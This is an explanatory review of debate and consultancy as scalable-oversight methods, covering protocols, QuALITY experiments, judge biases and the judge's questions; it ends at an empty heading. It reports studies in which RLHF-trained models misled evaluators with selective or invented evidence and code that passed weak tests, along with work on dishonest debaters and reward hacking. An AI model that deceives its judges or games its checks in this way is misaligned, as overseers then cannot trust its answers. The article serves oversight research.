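# Debate and Consultancy for Supervising Stronger AI Models, and the Use of Verified Quotations

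## Why a weaker judge needs help, and how this is tested

Debate and consultancy are methods for checking the answers of an AI model that knows more, or reasons better, than the person or model checking it. In a debate, two experts (usually AI models, sometimes people) argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who is a less informed person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. In consultancy, the judge hears only one expert. Both methods belong to research on scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of what a task requires. In many experiments, the experts can also show the judge quotations from a document that the judge cannot read, once software has confirmed that the quoted words appear in it.

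Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The ratings stand in for what developers want, which for a factual question is a correct answer. This works as long as the raters can recognize a correct answer. When they cannot, training rewards whatever looks correct, and the model may learn only to sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out.

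Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs, and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after RLHF. The evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Correctness barely improved, yet approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The reading model had become better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors.

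The programming result is less surprising than the reading result because the reward gave the model an obvious shortcut. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues defined the reward as passing the two simplest tests for each problem. For the reading questions, one of the rewards came from a large public collection of user preferences, and nothing in it was designed to encourage deception, but evaluators still accepted more wrong answers. Longer deadlines would presumably have helped these evaluators, who could have done both tasks given enough time, but would not help with a task that is entirely beyond the evaluator's ability.

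### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second model, as strong as the first, to expose the first one's mistakes. Both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which gave more information that was true and useful. The game is zero-sum, and the models train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, a user can ask for the answer and skip the debate.

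In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before that answer would have missed the faster service, and possibly the passport problem too. The debate stays short because it follows one line of dispute instead of listing every argument for each place. An analogy from complexity theory suggests that a limited judge could in principle settle very hard questions this way.

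Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained to win should become honest even though nobody tells it which answers are correct. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that experiments must settle for each kind of question.

Whether the claim holds depends heavily on the judge. People show belief bias, which means they tend to accept or reject an argument according to whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may need premises that the judge will not accept. The judge must also be able to follow the dispute to a step he or she can check. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed to a single inference between terms the judge has never seen, and they concede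 that this will leave readers uneasy. Finally, the debate must converge, because if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the verdict depends on who spoke last. Experimenters can at least detect that failure by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement.

The debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Training a model against copies of itself meets this condition. Their interests must also be opposed, because if both could earn a reward for appearing honest, they could settle on the same falsehood. Finally, they have to play close to their best. The theory is less reassuring here, because it describes optimal play and real models fall short of it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in training in which both models become honest and lose the habit of catching lies, so whichever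 one starts lying again wins for a while.

Finally, debate requires some evidence that neither side can fake. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers it. In later experiments with written sources, verified quotations provide this evidence.

The conditions on the judge seem harder to meet than those on the debaters, because developers can change a training scheme far more freely than they can change people. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk by a member of the New York University group behind much of the later work, raises the possibility that human judges keep making the same mistakes on some topics or types of argument, however much training they get. The speaker found little evidence either way, because no established scientific field seems to cover the question.

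### Testing with the answer on file

Nobody can check a judge's answer to a question that no human can answer, so researchers use questions that somebody can answer and give the experts an artificial advantage over the judge. Bowman and colleagues developed an early version of this design from sandwiching, a 2021 proposal by Cotra in which the model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. In their example, people with no medical training would try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians would grade the result only at the end.

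Bowman and colleagues also introduced a shortcut that most later experiments use. They took multiple-choice questions from existing tests, so an answer key replaced the specialists. The judge never sees the key. The experimenter uses it afterwards to compute judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge finally answers correctly.

The test only works if the judge is weaker than the expert, which may not be true of every judge. Bowman and colleagues had two groups of five participants, and in each group one person working alone beat the model's best result. On one set of exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because a participant who does not need the model cannot show whether its help is useful.

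Most debate experiments also depart from the 2018 rules in how debaters get their answers. The rules let debaters choose their own answers, and even let both defend the same one. For experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the truth and the other a lie, reasoning that if the honest side can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy. Later researchers mostly did the same.

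The long-term worry is about models that reason better than we do, but in 2018 no such models existed for most tasks, so Irving and colleagues instead used models that had more information than the judge. In their first experiment, the debaters could see an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy was 59% when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% when they were chosen through debate. Experiments with text work in much the same way. In a hidden-text setting, the experts can read the source and the judge cannot. In a visible-problem setting, the judge sees everything the experts see but is less capable.

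In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recommend hiding the text from the judge for practical reasons. A judge who can see the whole problem can ignore the debate and work out the answer alone. Hiding the text also lets the experimenter use the strongest available model as the judge, which matters because weaker models of the time were easily misled by trivial features of an argument. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object that this limit on the judge is artificial. Superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematics, logic and creativity as well as in what they have read, so Kenton and colleagues added tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge.

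The objection affects how far the results generalize. When the text is hidden, one well-chosen quotation can give the judge the missing information, and a judge as capable as the debaters will know how to use it. If the judge can already see the whole problem, there may be nothing left to reveal, and the honest debater has to get a weaker reasoner to understand why a step fails. Success with hidden stories is poor evidence that this will work.

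A capability gap is harder to establish than an information gap, because a model that is weaker overall may still be competent on a given topic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore measures each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate begins. The debater stays the same, so any difference in the size of the gap comes from the judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses expert-level reasoning tasks on which even leading models make mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge marks each debater's answer correct or incorrect separately and may reject both. This is closer to real supervision, where there is no guarantee that either answer is right.

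### The QuALITY reading test

Most of the hidden-text experiments use the same dataset, *QuALITY*, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test whether language models could understand long documents. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers, most of whom had a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and then wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

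Two sets of readers then tried every question. Five people saw the question first, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and got another five seconds to choose an answer. Three or five others read the text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that the untimed readers found ambiguous, or on which no answer won a majority. They labeled a question hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and almost exactly half of the final set was hard. These questions are difficult to answer by skimming or keyword search, and, one hopes, from a single quotation. When a new group read the full text, the majority answer of three people was correct on 89% of the hard questions.

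Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both narrow the set further, to stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most of these are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Khan and colleagues keep a question only if every unhurried reader answered it correctly and fewer than half of the hurried ones did. In their human experiments, they also allow only one question per story, because judges remember stories they have already encountered. That left 200 usable questions.

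They then cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the "best distractor," which is the wrong answer the unhurried readers picked as the most tempting. A judge who guesses will therefore be right half the time. Khan and colleagues found on other datasets that a model told to defend a wrong answer would often concede, apparently because its training had favored honesty. When a debater concedes, the judge can reach the correct verdict without having to weigh the arguments. A tempting distractor and a long story full of quotable passages give the dishonest side material for an argument. Kenton and colleagues generally drew the wrong answer at random, so their version of a question may be easier than the same question in the other two studies.

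The stories are fiction so that judges cannot answer from general knowledge. One question, from the easier half of the dataset, asks what Russell fears most, with the options disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. The answer can only be found in the story. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before any argument began, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. Using fiction works well but probably not perfectly. When Khan and colleagues gave judges only the question and the two answers, models did no better than chance (48%) while people reached 60%, though on just 24 questions. The wording of the answers may hint at which one is correct. The stories are also on the web, so experimenters have to keep human judges offline and allow for the chance that a model acting as judge saw the text in training.

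Experimenters have to keep debates on QuALITY short, whatever filtering they apply. Every round reveals a little more of the story, and *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* notes that a long enough debate would end up quoting all of it. The judge could then read the story and ignore the debaters. The same talk presents GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a harder successor. Scientists from other fields do poorly on it even after searching online for half an hour or more, so a judge has reason to rely on the experts for more than access to a text.

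### Debate without a judge

Many papers use the word "debate" to mean multi-agent debate, in which several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. There is usually no weaker judge. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting among the agents as one of the most straightforward ways to choose the final answer. The aim is to get a more accurate answer from the models, not to test whether someone less capable could tell a good answer from a bad one.

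Much of the benefit of multi-agent debate seems to come from majority voting. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk, and attributes most of the gain to the vote. With one small model, a majority vote raised average accuracy over seven tests from 72% to 77% before any agent had read another's answer. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) builds on that result by adding the previous round's majority answer to each agent's prompt. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) mentions that discussion can also do harm, since agents may drift toward a shared wrong answer under social pressure. That paper also lists the judged debates of Khan and colleagues under multi-agent debate, which shows how easily the two methods are confused.

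Khan and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate did worse than the best single-model method. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both these results and the voting results are weak evidence about whether debate helps a weaker judge. Voting relies on errors being scattered, so that the correct answer gets the most votes. A supervisor cannot count on this when all the voters are copies of a model that has learned to give the same convincing wrong answer.

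## How to set up and run a debate

In most judged debates, the organizers choose a question and two answers and assign one answer to each debater. Both debaters write an opening statement and then rebut each other until the transcript closes, and the judge gives a verdict. Many of the detailed rules are meant to keep the judge from being influenced by anything other than the content of the arguments, such as their length, their position on the page or the time they took to write. Two published protocols show the main choices: the New York University protocol, which Michael and colleagues developed mainly for human debaters, and the one Khan and colleagues built for language models.

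### Choosing the question and assigning the sides

A good question has one answer that informed people would accept and one wrong answer plausible enough to defend. Even careful filtering lets some faulty questions through. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters afterwards to rate the answer marked correct, the debaters called it arguable 10% of the time and wrong 3%. Faulty questions contributed to 13% of the judges' mistakes in debates between people. A single quotation also should not be enough to settle the question, so they kept only questions that earlier readers had rated as needing more than a sentence or two of context.

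The organizers then assign the sides at random, so the judge starts from even odds. Model debaters should receive identical instructions apart from the answer they must defend. Khan and colleagues tried giving the dishonest debater extra tips on deception. Judge accuracy rose, but usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer. Different instructions can also create differences in style that the judge can use to identify the dishonest debater. For a real question, where nobody knows the answer, the organizers would not know which debater to give the tips to.

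Judge accuracy is a poor guide when choosing prompts because concessions inflate it, as the failed experiment with tips also shows. Khan's team instead looked for prompts that helped debaters win more often across both sides, which rewards skill at defending both right and wrong answers. With Claude 2.1, they reduced concessions by adding a message in which the debater confirmed its assigned answer before starting.

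### Writing the speeches

Both protocols collect the opening statements simultaneously, so neither debater sees the other's. A debater who spoke first could frame the whole dispute. Michael and colleagues also wanted the dishonest debater to invent a convincing story without first seeing the honest debater's account.

After the openings, the New York debaters alternate. Each can reply to what the other has just written, which gives the judge a single line of argument to follow, but the debater who goes second always has the last word. In Khan and colleagues' debates, both debaters write at the same time in every round, so neither gets the last word, but each reply comes a round late. Kenton and colleagues tested both alternating and simultaneous debates between models and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. But all their judges were models, and a clear line of argument may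 matter more to human judges.

Simultaneous rounds have an advantage when a model is the judge. Because no speech answers another from the same round, software can swap the two sides in a finished transcript and show it to the judge again. Khan and colleagues left names and answer letters out of the debaters' prompts to allow this, since a speech that attacked "Debater B" would make no sense after the swap.

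Their debaters also needed advice about what to do in each round, because without it the models often repeated their own case and ignored the opponent's. The prompts told them to open with enough context for someone who had not read the story, to criticize the opponent in the second round, and to answer criticism in the third. Each debater also had a scratchpad for planning, hidden from the opponent and the judge, where the prompt suggested listing possible quotations. The scratchpad made both models tested more persuasive, and it helped GPT-4-Turbo more than any other prompt change in the comparison. It has to stay hidden because a debater may write there that it thinks the answer it plans to defend is false.

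How long a debater takes to write can also reveal which side is lying. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer, so their software held back each round's speeches until both were ready.

Length limits stop a debater from winning by volume and, when the judge cannot see the source, limit how much of it the debaters can reveal. The New York limit is 750 characters a turn, of which at most 250 can be quotation, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round. In pilots, debaters did not always fill longer turns, and they struggled to make a coherent argument in shorter ones.

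Models are bad at keeping to a requested length. Khan and colleagues asked for arguments of 100 words and accepted anything from 70 to 150, but Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested. The software therefore generated three candidates for each argument it needed and discarded any outside the range. If too few were left, it shortened overlong candidates to fit.

### Closing the transcript and taking the verdict

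A debate needs a rule for when it ends. In early pilots at New York University, the debaters continued until both agreed to stop, and debates often ended too soon because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case was. Michael and colleagues then let the judge decide when to stop. The judge could also comment between rounds.

To make judges weigh the value of another round against its cost, they scored each judge as

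score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer, the score is about −3.42. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1. Because confident mistakes cost so much, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The penalty for continuing is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it adds just two percentage points of confidence.

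Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to their answer, with no deduction for length. If each round also lowered their score, a debater who expected to lose could gain by making a bad argument to end the debate sooner.

Judges still stopped too early. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in debates between people, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. Khan and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of rounds at three. But debaters then know that nobody will answer their last speech, so a late lie is less risky than it would be if the judge could always ask for another round.

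The judge also needs a rule for handling lies. In the 2018 proposal, a debater caught lying loses automatically. The New York judges instead estimated which answer the question writer had marked correct, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges could not always tell whether a statement was a lie. They still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. But in at least one debate, the debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help, and an automatic penalty would have made the wrong answer win.

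The main settings of the two protocols compare as follows.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | People, and GPT-4 in some debates | Language models |
| Order of speeches | Simultaneous openings, then alternating | Simultaneous in every round |
| Limit per speech | 750 characters, at most 250 of them quotation | 150 words |
| Limit on the whole debate | None; the judge decides when to stop | Three rounds, 900 words |
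| Verdict | A probability for each answer | A choice of answer; human judges also state their confidence |
| Precaution | Speeches held back until both are ready | Model judges see each transcript twice, with the sides swapped |

The protocols are closer in length than their different units make them seem. A turn of 750 characters is roughly 125 words, and sessions in New York averaged about 1,000 words. The more important difference is who decides when a session ends. A fixed length makes protocols easier to compare, because every judge reads about the same amount. The New York rule is closer to real supervision, where a judge could stop once the answer seemed clear.

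### Biases of model judges

Model judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of debates, but they respond to features unrelated to who is right. Khan and colleagues documented this in 2024 in GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

In one experiment, two debater models were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates. Longer arguments won more often. They can also contain more evidence, so the experiment does not fully isolate the judge's bias toward length. It still shows why experimenters need a word limit, since without one they cannot tell whether a new prompt has made the debater better or just wordier. A limit solves most of this problem. It is less clear that a limit helps human judges, since 9 of the 16 who answered a survey found longer arguments easier to judge.

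Judges also favored answers based on their position, so swapping A and B could reverse the verdict even when the arguments were the same. The effect was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. To correct for this, the judge read every transcript in both orders. Kenton and colleagues also found position bias, and more of it in debate than in other protocols, but judging in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy. They recommend randomizing which answer comes first instead, which requires half as many judgments.

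This disagreement probably comes from a difference in set-up. According to Kenton's team, the earlier study always put the correct answer first when it used a single order, so a judge that preferred A looked more accurate than it was. Random placement makes the bias favor right and wrong answers equally often, so it doesn't skew the average. Individual verdicts can still depend on the order. Randomizing is therefore enough for an experimenter who only needs an average, but someone who plans to act on each verdict, for example by using it to reward a model in training, has good reason to run the judge on both orders.

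Model judges are also overconfident. Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer. The model was overconfident on transcripts where human judges were underconfident. It was usually less confident when swapping the order changed its verdict, but it appears to have been over 98% confident both times in a quarter of these reversals. A second reading in the opposite order would catch these cases, but discarding low-confidence verdicts would not.

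Another countermeasure is to ask the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason before each verdict and sampled its answers so that they would vary. Three votes raised accuracy in debates by about four percentage points, cutting errors by 19%, and further votes did not raise it further. The size of this gain, measured in 2024, may not carry over to current models. Voting does not fix a bias that affects every vote. When the same judge heard only one expert, extra votes made it slightly less accurate. Pooling different people helped more. Combining up to six human verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

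Other ways of improving the judge have been less reliable. Khan and colleagues gained about six points with GPT-4-Turbo by adding a few example debates with their correct verdicts to its prompt. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found no significant benefit from up to six examples. They also found that asking the judge to reason before answering either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge gives less attention to the debaters' better reasoning when it works through the question itself.

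More recent models show different weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles that the judge could see in full. Some judges accepted too many wrong answers, and hearing a model defend its own answer made judges more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. Claude Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many correct answers when it saw them without any argument. Plain accuracy can hide both biases. For example, if 80% of the proposed answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything scores 80%. The study therefore scores judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two results, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores only 50%.

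Two of the five judges also largely stopped checking answers for themselves once they could read another model's criticism. In a review of transcripts behind correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem independently in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, depending on whether it had read a defense of the answer. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop, while the three stronger judges kept checking. The weaker judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the review covered only a sample of the programming transcripts. Still, it makes sense to read some of a judge's reasoning before relying on its verdicts, because a word limit or a swapped transcript would not reveal this problem.

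### Who chooses the answers

In assigned debate, the organizers choose which answer each model defends. This guarantees that one side is right and gives the judge no reason to favor either side in advance. However, one model usually has to defend an answer it would not have given, which is not how a developer would use debate to check a model's own work.

Open debate is closer to that use. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers, and the other has to oppose it. Kenton and colleagues created this condition without running new debates. They asked the debater model each question directly, then went back to the assigned debates and labeled the side that had defended the model's own answer as the protagonist. This analysis shows whether judges notice when the stronger model's own answer is wrong. The protagonist was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text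 questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images, so its opponent was usually defending a wrong answer.

Proposer-critic debate removes the requirement that the two models disagree. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer writes its own solution. The critic reads it and records whether it agrees before either model makes a speech. The models then argue for their positions in two rounds, speaking simultaneously in each, and cannot change sides. The judge decides only whether the proposer's solution is correct, so both models can win or both can lose.

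An invented question shows the difference. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original?

In an assigned debate, the judge sees the question and two answers, "the same" and "4% lower." Debater A has to defend "the same" and opens by saying that adding a fifth and taking off a fifth cancel out. Debater B's opening, written at the same time, gives the example of a $100 coat whose price rises to $120 and then falls by $24 to $96. In the next round, A replies that the cut is 20% of the original price, or $20. B can answer that claim only in the third round, by pointing to the words "the new price" in the question. The judge can check those words and should choose "4% lower." A may have known from the beginning that this answer was correct, but its instructions did not allow it to say so.

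In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer gives its own answer without being supplied two options. Suppose it answers "the same." The judge sees that answer, the critic's recorded disagreement and the speeches, in which the critic might use the same $100 example. The judge then marks "the same" as incorrect, without having to decide what the right answer is. But if the critic makes the same mistake as the proposer, the judge sees two stronger models agreeing that the price has not changed, and has to find the error alone. This is a real risk, because the critics in the 2026 study accepted wrong answers more often than they invented objections to correct ones.

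## Letting the judge ask questions during a debate

In an interactive debate, the judge can respond after each round, and both debaters see the response before they write again. The judge in a static debate only reads the finished transcript. Khan and colleagues tested an interactive version in which the judge can make a statement between rounds, for example to ask for clarification or to question one debater. The New York University protocol gives the judge more control. On each turn, the judge can write up to 750 characters to ask questions, explain a doubt, or tell a debater what they must prove to win. The judge also gives each answer a probability, which the debaters can see, and decides whether to continue or end the debate.

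Questions from the judge should help because debaters do not otherwise know what the judge has failed to understand. Michael and colleagues saw this problem in pilots where the judge stayed silent. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes confused about basic points without either debater knowing.

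One of their transcripts shows how a judge's comments can correct this. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a science fiction story, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge started at 50% and moved to 70% for B after the opening statements, explaining that A's evidence had not mentioned arms. A pointed out that it had. The judge admitted the mistake, moved to 60% for A, and asked A to show how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. A then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99% for A, which was correct. Michael and colleagues chose this transcript as an example of debate working well, so it doesn't show how often questions help.

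The judge's comments can also help a dishonest debater, who learns which claims are working by seeing the judge's probability move. Comments can influence a later judge as well. Before reusing the New York debates to train a model judge, Khan and colleagues removed the human judge's last comment because it often revealed which answer that person was leaning towards.

### What another round costs the judge

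The New York judges could keep asking questions for as long as they liked. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who continues for two extra rounds and stops with 84% on one answer scores about −0.35 if that answer is right (−0.25 from the logarithm and −0.10 for the rounds). If it is wrong, the judge has put only 16% on the correct answer and scores about −2.74. Stopping immediately at 50% would have scored −1.

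In the same example, the judge does best by reporting honestly. If the judge is 84% sure, reporting 84% gives an average score of about −0.73. Claiming 99% would lower the average to −1.18, because the rare mistakes would be penalized so heavily, and claiming 60% would lower it to −0.93. Michael and colleagues prove that, in general, any report that differs from the judge's real belief lowers the expected score. The penalty for continuing does not change this, since it is the same whatever probability the judge reports.

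The penalty does affect when the judge should stop: another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects to gain more than 0.05 bits of information from it. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely answers. An undecided judge would gain about 0.05 bits from a round that made them 63% confident in one answer.

By this standard, most of the New York sessions were not worth the judge's time. The table gives averages for each kind of session, including consultancies, in which the judge questioned a single expert.

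| Setting | Rounds | Bits gained per round | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Debates between people were the only setting where the information judges gained per round outweighed the penalty for continuing, and where their average score was higher than the −1 they could have got by stopping at the start. In the other three settings, judges still chose the right answer at least about three-quarters of the time. Confident mistakes must therefore have cancelled most of what they learned, and the penalty for continuing pushed their average score below −1.

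In debates between people, 25% of the mistaken verdicts came after a single round and 8% came right after the judge had switched sides. There were only about 24 mistaken verdicts, so these percentages amount to roughly six debates and two debates. To tell whether stopping early caused the mistakes, we would also need to know how many correct verdicts came just as quickly.

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped early partly to avoid the time and effort of another round, which the score did not include. The small score penalty for continuing probably does not explain the early stopping, since judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, which affected only their leaderboard rank. The same rule therefore probably would not make judges patient in other experiments.

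### Testing the effect of questions

In the most direct test of whether letting the judge ask questions helps, Khan and colleagues gave human judges both static and interactive debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters. All the debates lasted three rounds, so an interactive judge could comment twice. Accuracy was identical in the two formats, which surprised the researchers because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever they are least sure about.

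The test was large enough to rule out a big benefit but not a small one. It used 47 questions and 953 verdicts, spread over two kinds of debate and two kinds of consultancy. With roughly 240 verdicts for each, it could easily have missed a real difference of five points.

Results were worse when a model asked the questions. Khan and colleagues ran interactive debates on 400 questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the questioner, then gave the transcripts to three model judges. Interaction lowered accuracy, and none of the judges benefited from it. Two of the judges had not asked the questions, so the questions may not have addressed what they were unsure about. That cannot explain the result for the third judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which had asked the questions itself.

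There is little newer evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions preliminary experiments with Qwen3.5-122B in which letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy, so the main study left questions out. The judge could see the tasks in full, which would extend the null result beyond hidden texts. However, the remark appears in the description of consultancy, and it is unclear whether the experiments included debates.

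Two other recent studies used human judges but did not compare debates with and without questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. The judges could question either of two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When they could question only a single model, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%, so asking questions was evidently not enough without an opposing debater.

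In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by contrast, the judges only read the debates. Each debater had three turns and was not told what the judge believed. Accuracy still rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which shows that people can benefit from a debate without taking part in it. Comparing the two studies can't show that silent judges learn more, because the studies used different debaters and topics, and the judges in the second one started from a much lower accuracy.

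This also weakens one explanation for an earlier failure. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer reading questions. Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that the judges could not ask questions. But judges could not ask questions in the 2024 study's static debates either, and human judges did well. Michael and colleagues also suggested that the 2022 judges may have paid less attention to the debaters because they had 90 seconds to search the text themselves, and this explanation now looks more likely.

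### Do extra rounds help?

A judge who asks questions usually also gets more rounds of argument, which could affect accuracy even without the questions. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds for model judges and found that accuracy was highest after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in later rounds, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. They still used three rounds, to leave room for criticism and defense.

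They suggest that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as rounds continue. But when they used GPT-4-Turbo to choose the most persuasive of several draft speeches, in later rounds it rated the dishonest debater's drafts as less likely to win. GPT-3.5-Turbo's decline may therefore be due more to a weak judge losing track of a long transcript than to the strength of the dishonest side.

In consultancy, extra rounds did make model judges more accurate overall, even though both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive over time. Khan and colleagues think the judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant as it asked more questions. Each extra round also added a question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of hearing more from the consultant. It is still the best evidence that a model judge's questions can be useful.

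Other studies of model judges disagree about the best number of rounds, perhaps because their tasks differ:

- In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, rebuttals made no measurable difference to verdicts.
- *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used debate to help a model judge assess safety. Its kappa score, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then slipped to 0.72 after five.
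- *MADRAG* (2026) had a model grade essays after reading an advocate and a skeptic, and found one round much more stable than two.
- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models to win debates about mathematics. When they made the judge weaker, the models learned to exploit its errors faster, but an added rebuttal made up for this.

The last result is a reason not to assume that one round is generally enough. Extra speeches may do little to improve the verdict on a single transcript but still matter in training, where a model has many chances to find a lie that the judge will accept. None of these four results involves questions from the judge.

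### Why questions may add so little

Ignored questions seem to explain few of the judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found an unanswered question from the judge in only 5% of them. The rate is higher for interactive debates alone, because the 5% also covers static debates, where judges couldn't ask questions. If half of the mistakes came from interactive debates, the rate among those would be about 10%, still far below the 67% of mistakes in which the honest debater chose poor quotations.

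Ignored requests were a bigger problem in the New York debates with GPT-4. Judges complained that they could not reliably get new quotations from the model, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for human debaters. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may no longer have this weakness.

Another possible reason is that judges ask poor questions. A judge who has not read the story may not know which part would settle the dispute, and can only ask for more of what the debaters have already mentioned. The New York judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, which makes it harder for a debater to choose a misleading extract. They also found that asking a dishonest model to summarize the whole story, or to discuss the other answer, sometimes made it reveal the truth. That worked because of how the models were trained, and a model trained to win debates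 would presumably learn not to reveal it. None of these studies compares good questions with bad ones, so it is still a guess that question quality matters.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the opponent already does most of the questioning. An honest debater has read the source and can see what the other side left out, so the rebuttal may answer the judge's question before the judge thinks of it. This would explain why questions seemed to help model judges in consultancy, where nobody else challenges the expert, but not in debate. It also fits a survey in which 81% of the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. A question that produces more argument but no new quotation is therefore unlikely to change their minds.

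### When to let the judge ask

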